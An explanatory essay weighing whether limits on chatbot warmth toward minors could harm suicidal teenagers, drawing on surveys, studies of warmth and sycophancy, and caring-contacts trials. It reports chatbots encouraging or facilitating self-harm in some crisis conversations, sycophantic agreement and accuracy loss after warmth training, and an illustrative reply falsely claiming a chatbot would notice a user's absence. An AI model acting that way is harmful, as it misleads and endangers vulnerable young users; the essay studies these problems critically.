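# Could withholding warmth from minors harm at-risk young people who tell an AI assistant about their distress?

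## Young people, distress and chatbots: the question and the argument

AI chatbots are programs that hold open-ended conversations in ordinary language. Some, like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are general-purpose assistants that people use for homework, searching and writing. Others, like Replika and Character.AI, are companion chatbots, which sustain a human-like relationship over many conversations. Minors use both kinds, and some tell a chatbot about their distress, including thoughts of suicide they may not have mentioned to anyone else.

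Since about 2024, companies and, more recently, lawmakers have been restricting how affectionate and human-like a chatbot may be with users under 18. Their main aim is to prevent emotional dependence, in which a user finds it hard to rely less on a chatbot for comfort and this reliance impairs their life or replaces human support. But the restrictions could also make a chatbot respond more coldly when a suicidal teenager confides in it. In this debate, warmth means wording that conveys kindness, understanding and concern for the user, without necessarily agreeing with them.

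Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide, or is worried about someone who is, can call or text 988 or text HOME to 741741. Children in the UK can call Childline on 0800 1111.

### Suicidal thoughts, self-harm and telling someone

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts with intent or a plan. A suicide attempt is an act a person carries out with at least some intent to die, whether or not it causes injury. Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate harm to one's own body with no intent to die. Surveys often use only the term "self-harm", which can include both suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-injury.

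Clinicians and researchers commonly grade suicidal thoughts with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which Kelly Posner and colleagues published in 2011. It has five levels of ideation:

1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up;
2. active thoughts of ending one's life, with nothing more specific;
3. active thoughts that include a possible method, without intent to act;
4. active thoughts with some intent to act, but no specific plan;
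5. active thoughts with both intent and a specific plan.

Separate items record behaviour, including attempts, preparations and non-suicidal self-injury. Levels 4 and 5 usually call for an urgent assessment. A survey question such as "have you thought about ending your life?" does not distinguish a teenager at level 2 from one at level 5, though the two need very different replies.

Disclosure means telling someone, or a chatbot, about distress or suicidal thoughts. Help-seeking means turning to another person or a service for help. Researchers measure the intention to seek help separately from the act, because people who intend to seek help often don't. By these definitions, a girl who tells a chatbot that she wants to die has disclosed her distress but has not yet sought help.

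### How many minors turn to chatbots

Estimates run from under 3% to nearly 60%, and most of the spread probably comes from the questions.

McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in the autumn of 2025 (*How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026). Twelve per cent had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. The share was 21% among Black teenagers, 13% among Hispanic teenagers and 8% among White teenagers. In another national survey, by the Rithm Project, 18% of teenagers used AI for "personal and relational support" (cited in Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI*, 2026).

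*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, JAMA Pediatrics, 2026) reports a slightly higher figure. Of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 surveyed in November 2025, 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice. The question covered advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and a similar survey a year earlier had produced 13.1%, according to *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the announcement from RAND, the research organisation that ran the survey. The sample includes adults, though, who were more likely than minors to use chatbots this way. Respondents aged 18 to 21 had 3.65 times the odds of those aged 12 to 14, so the share among minors must be below 19.2%. A percentage in the teens fits the American national surveys, but Pew and RAND both collected their data in 2025, so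 the share today is probably higher.

Estimates of how many young people in England use AI for mental health support depend heavily on how the question is worded. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, analysed a school survey from early 2025 and found a figure of 2.7%. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers*, which covers nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, reports 25%. Okechukwu and colleagues think their figure may be conservative because their survey asked students where they had got mental health support and listed chatbots next to specialist services, while many other studies ask what people use AI for. A teenager who complained to ChatGPT about a bad week might well mention it in the second kind of survey but not the first. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots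 for mental health support*, mentions a review in which published estimates ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users, for much the same reason.

The highest figure for minors came from the most loosely worded question. The Jed Foundation (2026), an American suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students, and nearly three in five said they had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. The students came from schools enrolled in the charity's programmes, so they are not a national sample.

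### Whether the users are the ones at risk

Young people who use chatbots for support are, on average, more vulnerable than those who don't. In the English school data, students who had ever harmed themselves had 1.39 times the odds of using a chatbot for support, after Okechukwu and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, and students who were often lonely had 1.58 times the odds. Symptoms of depression and anxiety were also associated with higher odds. The Jed Foundation found a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviours among students who used AI for emotional support or companionship. In the Youth Endowment Fund's sample, 12% of teenagers had thought about ending their life in the past year. Among victims of serious violence in that sample, 38% had used a chatbot for mental health support, compared with 23% of teenagers who had not experienced it.

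None of this establishes cause and effect. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, says in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data cannot show whether AI makes students worse or distressed students turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, suspects both. At-risk minors would be among the users either way, but the direction of causation matters a great deal for judging whether the conversations help them.

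These surveys count minors who use chatbots for support, and some count minors with suicidal thoughts, but none reports how many minors told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Individual cases, including those of teenagers who died and whose families have sued, show that this happens, but not how often.

### How many tell nobody else

McBain and colleagues also report that 63.3% of the young people who used chatbots for mental health advice had told no one that they used them. This figure doesn't measure how many had told someone about their distress. A boy might talk to his mother about his anxiety every week and never mention that he also asks ChatGPT about it. In the same study, respondents who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had nearly twice the odds of using a chatbot for advice, so at least some of those who kept their chatbot use to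 themselves had told a doctor how they felt.

The English survey is more directly relevant. Of the 662 students who had used AI for mental health support, 92.1% had also had some other kind of support in the past year, and 46.1% had used formal health or social care services. The other 52 students, out of more than 24,000 surveyed, had used only AI. Together with those whose other sources were all online, they made up 16.5% of the 662.

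So teenagers with only a chatbot to talk to are a small minority of users, at least in English schools in early 2025. The survey may have missed some of them. Nearly 8,000 students who agreed to take part stopped before the relevant questions, and a school survey does not reach children who are out of school. Students who used "other support" at some point in a year may also have told nobody about suicidal thoughts. Okechukwu and colleagues describe the students who rely on online sources alone as clinically relevant and harder for ordinary services to find.

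The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) summarises a national study of people aged 13 to 24, in which 12% of those with mental health struggles had used generative AI for support. These users reported more barriers to professional care, including cost, lack of support from a caregiver and not knowing that help was available. Many said that AI was easier than talking to people they knew and spared them from burdening anyone. Some children turn to both AI and human counsellors. Childline delivered 367 counselling sessions between April and September 2025 in which AI or chatbots came up, according to figures that its parent charity, the NSPCC, shared with PoliticsHome's sister magazine The House. That count, almost by definition, leaves out children who never reach a human counsellor.

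### Why lawmakers and companies began to limit warmth

The deaths of several teenagers after long, intimate exchanges with chatbots, and the lawsuits that followed, led legislators to act on a general unease about the technology. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, lists the design features that worry policymakers: sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery against the facts or the user's interests; simulated emotion and talk about the chatbot's own inner life; and parting lines such as "I'll miss you" that make it harder to log off. JCOTS considers adolescents more vulnerable than adults because their impulse control and emotional regulation are still developing. Google now bars its chatbot from simulating intimacy or acting as a companion to minors, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025, and legislators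 in more than 30 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026. JCOTS acknowledges that the science on minors is limited and that little of it establishes causes, but it still recommends legislation because some of the individual harms were extreme and it does not trust companies to fix the problem voluntarily.

### The argument that withholding warmth could do harm

The worry about these limits can be set out in five premises:

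1. Some at-risk minors disclose to chatbots.
2. Supportive contact reduces suicidal behaviour.
3. A chatbot's warmth does some of the same work.
4. Withholding that warmth reduces disclosure or help-seeking, or leaves the young person worse off.
5. The dependence that warmth may cause does not outweigh this loss.

If the first four claims are true, they are enough to show that limits on warmth could harm some young people. Concluding that the limits are a mistake also requires the fifth, which is a much bigger claim because it involves weighing a possible change in risk for a small number of suicidal minors against a possibly milder harm to a very large number of users.

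The most doubtful step in the argument is probably the one from human support to chatbot support. When a hospital writes to ask how a former patient is, the letter is evidence that somebody remembered them, which a chatbot's kind sentence is not. If supportive contact helps because a person has noticed, a chatbot's warmth may help very little. It might help somewhat if the benefit comes from feeling understood and less ashamed.

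The premise about withholding warmth has a different difficulty, because the effect could go either way. A teenager who gets a flat reply might close the window and tell nobody, or might turn to a parent or a friend, as supporters of the limits hope. Studies have to measure the effects on disclosure and help-seeking separately, since a warm reply could easily increase disclosure without changing help-seeking.

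### The opposing argument

Supporters of limits argue that young users become attached to a chatbot because it is always kind and available, and that it then takes the place of parents, friends and professionals. When a crisis comes, they say, the chatbot handles it badly and nobody else knows that anything is wrong. Hopelab, which funds and studies technology for young people's mental health, lists both emotional dependence and failure in a crisis among the risks.

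Figueroa (2026), a physician and researcher, argues from interviews with teenagers in *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond*. Asked what he would do without a chatbot, a 15-year-old boy said, "I probably would have asked my mom." They were discussing health symptoms, not suicidal thoughts, but the example shows a change that surveys can miss. A boy who used to ask his mother everything and now asks her occasionally would still count as having "other support" in the English data. The 92.1% figure is good evidence that chatbots have not completely replaced other support, but it is weak evidence against gradual replacement. In the national study of 13-to-24-year-olds, neutral or negative experiences were also more common when AI stood in for care than when it was one of several supports.

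Chatbots sometimes fail users in a crisis. JCOTS describes a 2025 test of 25 chatbots in which researchers simulated adolescents in emergencies, including suicidal ideation. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. The assistants recommended contacting a particular person or service in 73.3% of cases, compared with 11.1% for the companions. A second study examined the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm only 56.4% of the time and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10% of cases. Those percentages are a poor guide to the ordinary rate of failure, because the researchers picked users who reported harm and chatbots have changed since.

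It is less clear that warmth is to blame for it. Figueroa objects to chatbots that flatter, agree too readily and try to keep people talking. She proposes a chatbot that explicitly encourages teenagers to go to parents, friends, teachers or professionals, which it could do warmly. The opposing argument counts against warmth itself only if warmth still produces attachment after a company has removed the flattery and the pressure to stay.

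The two harms also develop at different speeds. Dependence builds up over weeks or months of ordinary chat, while the harm from a cold reply would happen in one conversation, perhaps in a few minutes. A chatbot that is reserved most of the time and warm in an emergency might therefore avoid both harms, but a teenager who has had months of reserved answers may not think of bringing an emergency to it.

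## What warmth consists of, and what it means to withhold it

Warmth has several parts, and a company can remove some of them from a chatbot and keep the others. The chatbot might stop calling itself a teenager's friend but still tell him that his day sounds awful, or it might answer politely and never mention feelings. People debating limits often treat warmth as a single quantity that a company turns up or down.

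### The parts of warmth

| Part | Example | What it implies about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous tone | "Thanks for explaining that." | Nothing |
| Acknowledging a feeling | "That sounds lonely." | Nothing |
| Expressed concern | "It's important that you're safe tonight." | Very little |
| Claim to feel | "It breaks my heart to hear that." | It has emotions |
| Promise of constant presence | "I'm always here for you." | It will be available and attentive |
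| Memory of earlier talks | "Last week you said lunch was the worst part." | It keeps a record of the user |
| Role of friend or partner | "As your best friend, I think..." | It has a relationship with the user |

A chatbot can be courteous, acknowledge what a young person says and express concern without saying anything about its inner life, but if it claims to have feelings or takes the role of a friend, it implies things about its inner life that may well be false. "I care" is hard to classify because it both expresses concern and claims a feeling. Much of the disagreement about minors is over sentences like this.

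Some researchers divide warmth more finely. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) simulated 2,240 conversations in which a chatbot displayed one of 15 behaviours or none in particular. Five of the behaviours are levels of acknowledgement, taken from a scale used in clinical psychology. At the lowest level the chatbot reflects back what the user has said. At the middle levels it names a feeling the user hasn't mentioned, explains the feeling by its causes, or calls it normal, and at the highest it recognises the user's strengths. An automated check found some form of acknowledgement in 57% of the conversations where the researchers had not asked for it. A rule against validating feelings would therefore change a great deal of ordinary chatbot conversation.

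Anthis and colleagues also asked adults to read the conversations and rate the chatbot, first 628 people in the United States and then 3,646 in four countries. On average, companion-like behaviour made the chatbot slightly less likable and less trusted. Endearments such as "my darling" consistently had this effect, as did dismissing the user's feelings. In the American study, the chatbot was also less likable when it said it was an AI. Because the raters were adults reading other people's conversations, and the younger half of the American sample showed no significant effect, the ratings are a poor guide to how a distressed 14-year-old would react. They do suggest that people respond differently to different companion-like behaviours.

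A single reply often both encourages companionship and sets boundaries. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent emotionally charged messages to four models and sorted phrases in the replies into these two categories. One message thanked the chatbot for being the only one who truly understood the user. OpenAI's o3-mini promised to be there at any hour, but also told the user that they deserved support from the people around them. Claude replied that it was glad the user felt understood, then encouraged them to look after their human relationships.

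Constant presence and memory are also features of the product, whatever words the chatbot uses. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, describes one user who valued getting support without waiting for permission, an appointment or another person. A company can stop its chatbot from writing "I'm always here", but the chatbot will still answer at any hour. If availability attracts a lonely teenager, a rule about wording won't do much to reduce the attraction.

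### Ways of withholding it

The mildest way to withhold warmth is a flat tone. *Friend or Tool* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 was noticeably more muted than its predecessor when it launched in August 2025, and that user complaints led the company to partly restore the older model within 24 hours. But a neutral tone can still seem warm. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on information search, participants gave a deliberately warm chatbot an average warmth score of 5.66 and a neutral one 4.78, which was still on the warm side of the scale. Experiments that compare "warm" with "neutral" chatbots may therefore underestimate the effect of a cold reply.

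Repeated reminders that the chatbot is an AI differ from withholding warmth because they add something to the conversation. A reminder can accompany a kind sentence, but it interrupts the conversation and may feel like a rebuff. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media respectively, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that mandatory reminders may do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and could worsen distress in people who are already isolated. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the argument. Their concern is reasoned, but not based on a trial. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

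Scripted replies give every user the same text when software detects a risk. The script can replace the chatbot's answer or accompany it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses a small AI model to scan conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts. When the model finds them, a banner with helplines appears, but Claude is still meant to reply with compassion, so the script doesn't take away warmth.

An assistant can also refuse the conversation the user asked for, or end it and cut off whatever might have followed. It can do either kindly, but both raise questions about what the young person does next, as well as about tone. Anthropic goes further and bars under-18s from its chatbot, disabling accounts it confirms belong to minors, so a 15-year-old who loses an account this way loses both the warm reply and the banner.

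Rules can restrict romantic roleplay without restricting acknowledgement or concern. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), for example, sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17 that call for extra care with romantic or sexualised roleplay. Under the same principles, the model should avoid condescending to teenagers, encourage offline relationships and be transparent. A broad ban on simulated emotion would go further and, read strictly, might even rule out "I'm sorry to hear that", which most people would regard as ordinary politeness.

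### How adolescents judged two styles

The most direct evidence on how adolescents respond to these differences comes from *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025). The researchers recruited 284 parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, through an American online panel. Everyone read two transcripts, in random order, in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The researchers generated both transcripts with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and kept them close in length, at 175 and 179 words.

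One chatbot used a relational style, in which the AI expresses feelings of its own and closeness to the user, and makes promises. It said it hated what had happened and was proud of the student, and added, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other used a transparent style, in which the AI is supportive but informational and acknowledges that it has no feelings. It told the student that many others feel the same way and cited research on teamwork. Both encouraged the student to raise the problem with the group.

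The adolescents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | Yes |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | Yes |
| Likability | 4.39 | 3.78 | Yes |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | Yes |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | No (p = 0.082) |

Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, which seems too strong. The relational chatbot scored 0.41 points higher on helpfulness, a larger gap than the one in trust. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p below 0.05), but that doesn't establish that the styles were equally helpful.

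When the researchers asked which chatbot they would rather use, 66.8% of the adolescents chose the relational one, 13.8% chose the transparent one and 19.4% thought both equally good. Parents, choosing for their child, were more cautious, but 53.4% still preferred the relational style, which the limits are meant to restrict, and 28.8% preferred the transparent one. The adolescents' percentages exclude 31 who gave none of these answers, 27 of whom did not want to chat with either. With those 31 included, about 60% preferred the relational chatbot and nearly one in ten wanted neither.

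The adolescents who preferred the relational style reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. On scales where the reference population has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, family relationships averaged 46.6 in the relational group and 51.9 in the transparent group, stress 55.8 and 51.6, and anxiety 51.3 and 44.9. The relational group also had poorer relationships with other children than those who liked both chatbots equally. Parent-reported depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

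Kim and colleagues describe the adolescents drawn to the relational style as socially and emotionally vulnerable, which is a little misleading because their anxiety score of 51.3 is close to average. The adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot were more unusual. They were considerably calmer than average, and there were only about 35 of them.

The experiment has other limits that matter more for suicidal teenagers. Participants read somebody else's conversation and never talked to either chatbot. The problem in that conversation was mild, and a child annoyed about a group project may want something quite different from a child who wants to die. A single survey also can't establish whether poor relationships lead adolescents to prefer a relational chatbot or whether something else explains both.

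The two styles also differed in too many ways to show which difference the adolescents were responding to. The relational chatbot claimed feelings, made promises and spoke informally to one particular student. The transparent chatbot did none of this, and it also talked about itself in the third person ("While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting"), which sounds odd in conversation. Even the student's lines varied, from "Today was awful" in one transcript to "Today wasn't good" in the other. The adolescents may have liked the relational chatbot's promise of constant presence, or they may have disliked the transparent chatbot's impersonal phrasing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that perceived warmth may have differed and suggest that future studies vary narrower elements, such as first-person pronouns or particular promises.

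*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a synthesis of evidence for policymakers and designers, treats this result as a sign that vulnerable adolescents run a higher risk of emotional reliance. Opponents of limits can reply that adolescents with weaker support at home would lose the style they prefer. Kim and colleagues recognise both readings and call the implication "double-edged", but they measured neither reliance nor benefit. The relational chatbot these children prefer could help them, harm them, or make little difference. The result does suggest that they would bear most of the harm from a mistake, whether the mistake was limiting the relational style or allowing it.

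### Warmth and sycophancy

Warmth differs from sycophancy, since a reply can disagree kindly or flatter curtly. But *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that replies people judged more empathetic also tended to seem more sycophantic to them, even without any special training for warmth. This may be partly because agreement often feels kind, whether or not it is warranted.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute tested whether making a model warmer also makes it less truthful. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in warmer language while preserving the content. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five models on the rewritten conversations and asked the original and warmer versions the same questions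 about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. When the user expressed sadness along with the question, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Many people in a crisis are both sad and mistaken about something, although the researchers tested factual errors and not hopeless beliefs about oneself.

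To test whether any extra training would have reduced accuracy in the same way, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the originals to 13 below. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, also reduced accuracy, but the loss was smaller and less consistent.

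This experiment combined several kinds of warmth. The study's earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting the replies. They called for caring language, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, and separately for closeness, with the voice of a trusted friend and a sense of ongoing rapport. Validation and a friend's voice could plausibly teach a model to agree with people, though it is harder to see how courtesy would. Because the models learned everything together, the results don't show which part made them less reliable, and they don't directly support a rule that removes only claims to have feelings.

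Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) later disputed this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training data with a larger set of 15,870 conversations and added a version that left the tone of the replies unchanged. Training on the unaltered replies also made models perform worse, sometimes by more than training on the warm replies did. On a test of common misconceptions, one model lost 9 points of accuracy with either version. On trivia, another lost 14 points with the unaltered replies and 5 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a mismatch between the chatty training conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

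Warmth may still be part of the problem. Shi and colleagues also trained models on 4,803 examples that more closely resembled the tests. In one version every reply was warm, and in the other the tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, firm where the user invited flattery, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. All three models did worse on a test of honesty when trained on the uniformly warm replies than on the varied ones. These models were small, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the Oxford team ran its cold-style comparison on larger ones. Both studies are probably partly right. Training can degrade a model whatever the tone, and uniform warmth can also make it somewhat less honest.

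Removing warmth does not remove sycophancy either. Shi and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions on two models, including one that called for direct answers without emotional language. Even under the best set, one model gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time and the other 77%. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), models were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters in nine of 13 cases. The other four showed no such link, and in one of them the more agreeable characters were moderately less sycophantic.

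Developers can also deliberately separate warmth from compliance with unsafe requests. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training method that made models safer and their wording warmer. The proposed explanation is that if the pattern of activity for warmth inside a model overlaps with the pattern for going along with unsafe requests, strengthening one strengthens the other. The new method left less overlap than ordinary warmth training in three of the four models.

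Anthropic's tests suggest a trade-off between reducing sycophancy and pushing back too much, which developers can manage but may not be able to eliminate. The company gave its late-2025 models older conversations in which Claude may already have been sycophantic, and measured how often they changed course. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back, did so 37% of the time, compared with 10% for Opus 4.5, but users sometimes found the pushback excessive. More recently, Anthropic halved the rate of sycophancy from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 in conversations about relationships. The company attributes part of an earlier improvement in conversations about suicide and self-harm to models acknowledging users' beliefs empathetically without reinforcing them.

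### One message, four replies

Suppose a 14-year-old girl writes to a chatbot, "nobody would notice if I was gone". The invented replies below differ only in their openings. She might be lonely after a bad day or thinking about suicide, so every reply ends with the same words: "Are you having thoughts of suicide? You can call or text 988 at any time, and please tell an adult you trust."

| Style | Opening | Parts of warmth |
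|---|---|---|
| Relational | "It breaks my heart to hear that. I'd notice, because I'm your friend and I'm always here. You told me last week how lonely lunch is." | Claim to feel ("breaks my heart"); role of friend; promise of constant presence; memory of earlier talks; acknowledging a feeling ("how lonely") |
| Warm, with no claim to feel | "Thank you for telling me. That sounds painfully lonely, and your safety matters." | Courteous tone ("thank you"); acknowledging a feeling ("painfully lonely"); expressed concern ("your safety matters") |
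| Transparent | "As an AI, I don't have feelings, but I can offer information and support. Many people your age feel invisible at times, and it can hurt a lot." | Courteous tone; acknowledging a feeling, though only in general terms |
| Flat | "This message may indicate a risk of suicide." | None |

The relational reply is the only one that directly contradicts what she wrote, and its claim is probably untrue, because most chatbots answer messages and do nothing when a user stops sending them. "I'd notice" might comfort her more than anything else in the table, but it presents a chatbot as the one who would miss her, when her fear is about people.

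The transparent reply is honest but badly timed. A girl who believes nobody would notice her absence first reads that the listener has no feelings. She might not mind, since she knows she is talking to a machine, or she might take it as confirmation of her belief. She could easily mistake the flat reply for an error message, even though it includes the right question and the right number.

None of the four is sycophantic. It would be sycophantic to agree that she would probably not be missed, even if the chatbot said so coldly. The warm reply acknowledges that she feels lonely without accepting her conclusion about other people.

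Different rules would exclude different openings in this table. A ban on chatbots claiming feelings or acting as a friend would rule out the relational opening but permit the warm one. Requiring the chatbot to mention being an AI in every reply would make the warm opening more like the transparent one, and replacing its own words with a compulsory script would leave something like the flat one. Someone could therefore object to scripts and still support a ban on claimed feelings. Kim and colleagues compared a relational chatbot with a transparent one, but neither transcript showed a chatbot speaking to the student personally and kindly without claiming to care.

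## Caring contacts: do messages of concern reduce suicidal behaviour?

The best evidence that supportive contact reduces suicidal behaviour comes from caring contacts, which are brief messages of concern that a hospital or clinic sends after a suicidal crisis and that ask nothing of the person. Researchers have tested them in randomised trials since about 1970. They are a good test because the original kind contains no therapy, advice or diagnosis, only a few friendly words, usually from someone the patient has met. If such messages prevent suicide attempts, then kindness, or knowing that somebody remembered, is probably part of the reason.

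### The San Francisco letters

The idea came from Jerome Motto, an American psychiatrist. While overseas in the Second World War, Motto had found letters comforting, even from people he did not know well, according to the University of Washington's *Caring letters show mixed results for veterans in crisis*. He thought regular contact might make a suicidal person feel less isolated, provided the other person started it and made no demands.

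*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) describes a trial that tested this. Between 1969 and 1974, the researchers interviewed 3,005 people who were in nine psychiatric units in San Francisco because they were depressed or suicidal. A month after each patient went home, the team checked whether they were still in treatment, and 843 had refused it or dropped out. The researchers randomly assigned 389 of these people to receive letters and had no further contact with the other 454.

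The staff member who had interviewed the patient in hospital, for two to four hours, wrote the letters. In one letter, the interviewer wrote "we hope things are going well for you" and added that the staff would be glad to get a note back. The staff typed each letter individually, varied the wording and responded to anything the patient had written. They took care not to suggest that they wanted information or expected the patient to do anything. The full schedule was 24 letters over five years, monthly at first and every three months by the end.

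The table gives the estimated share of each group who had died by suicide.

| Years since discharge | Letters | No letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 4.5% |

At two years, the difference was about one fewer death for every 53 people who received letters. It had nearly disappeared by the fifth year, and after 15 years there had been 25 suicides among the 389 people who received letters and 26 among the 454 who didn't.

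This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The two-year result depends on roughly two dozen deaths, and it was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.043), which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test, the usual choice, would give a p-value of about 0.09. The difference was not significant over the full five years. Motto and Bostrom had a reason to single out the first two years, when most suicides after discharge happen, but they do not say that they chose this period before looking at the results.

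They think the effect faded because the letters became less frequent and then stopped. That would fit their theory and mean that this kind of support works only while it continues. But an early gap that arose by chance would shrink in much the same way as more deaths occurred, so we can't tell from the trial which explanation is right.

The study also can't show how the letters helped, if they did. About a quarter of the recipients wrote back warmly, and one wrote, "Just knowing someone cares means a lot." Only 11 asked the staff to stop. But some patients and families turned to the letter writer in a new crisis because they were embarrassed about having refused care and didn't know how to get back into it. The letters gave them both a friendly message and the name of someone at the hospital who would help.

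### Postcards, texts and emails

Later researchers tested postcards, a cheaper format. In Australia, Carter and colleagues sent them to people after hospital treatment for self-harm. Recipients had far fewer repeat episodes in total than the control group, but about the same proportion had at least one. The cards may therefore have helped mainly a small number of people who would otherwise have returned to hospital repeatedly. In Iran, Hassanian-Moghaddam and colleagues found a clearer benefit, with fewer recipients reporting suicidal thoughts or attempts over the following year. In New Zealand, Beautrais and colleagues found no benefit after adjusting for how often patients had harmed themselves before the trial.

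Reviewers at Penn State who rate programmes for military families list all three trials among their evidence on caring contacts and call the overall results mixed. In some trials the benefit lasted only as long as the messages did, and in others there was no benefit. In a few, people who received messages had more repeat self-harm or worse symptoms than those who didn't. The reviewers won't rate caring contacts as "promising" until at least two more large trials show lasting benefits.

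The best-known trial of text messages took place in the American military. Comtois and colleagues randomly assigned 658 soldiers and Marines at risk of suicide to standard care, either alone or with 11 texts over a year, according to the Military Suicide Research Consortium. A clinician who had met the participant wrote each text, in the style of "Hey Joe- hope things are going well and you're having a good week", and answered any reply.

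The texts made no significant difference to the primary outcomes. Current suicidal thoughts were about as common and as severe in both groups, and so were incidents that signalled a risk of suicide. The secondary outcomes were better. Washington University in St. Louis' *Caring Contacts to Prevent Youth Suicide after an Emergency Department Visit* reports that the odds of having any suicidal thoughts during follow-up were 44% lower with the texts, and the odds of an attempt were 48% lower. Researchers name primary outcomes in advance so that they can't pick the flattering ones later, and when there are several secondary outcomes, one or two may look good by luck. The fall in attempts is encouraging, but on its own it would not be enough to show that the texts worked.

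Emails did worse in a trial by Luxton and colleagues, summarised in *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* (van Gelderen, Marquard and colleagues, 2026). Service members and veterans received 13 supportive emails over two years, with references to their hobbies, pets and other things they had mentioned at the first visit. They reported about as many suicide attempts and readmissions as people who got standard care. This counts somewhat against the idea that a message helps because it contains personal details, which any chatbot with a memory could supply.

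The American veterans' health service has also sent caring letters on a large scale. The medical news site MDedge reports that an analysis found no link between the letters and deaths from any cause or suicide-related events, but veterans who received them used more outpatient mental health care. That matches what Motto's team saw when patients came to the letter writers for a way back into treatment, and it suggests that caring contacts can help people get care.

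### What the pooled trials add

Suicide is rare even among people at high risk, so single trials are nearly always too small to detect an effect on deaths. A meta-analysis pools several trials to get a more precise estimate. The one that sticks most closely to Motto's model is by Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, in *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, who found only six randomised trials that qualified, with 6,218 participants in four countries. One year after people entered the trials, the three outcomes looked different:

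- for deaths by suicide, the results were compatible with either a decrease or an increase;
- for suicide attempts, caring contacts had a protective effect;
- for emergency visits and hospital stays, the results were again compatible with a change in either direction.

The attempts in this analysis were self-reported. People who have had a year of friendly messages from a clinic might be more or less willing to tell its researchers about an attempt. Hospital records don't have this problem, and they showed no clear benefit. But many attempts never lead to a hospital visit, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

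A broader review, *Acute-Phase Interventions After Self-Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence* (Roncete, Farhat and colleagues, 2026), found nearly the opposite pattern. It covered 60 trials in which help began within a month of an episode of self-harm. One category, brief intervention and contact, included letters, texts and postcards but also phone calls and in-person meetings. These interventions did not significantly reduce repeat self-harm at any point. But in the seven trials that followed people for more than a year, the odds of suicide were about a third of those under usual care (odds ratio 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.79).

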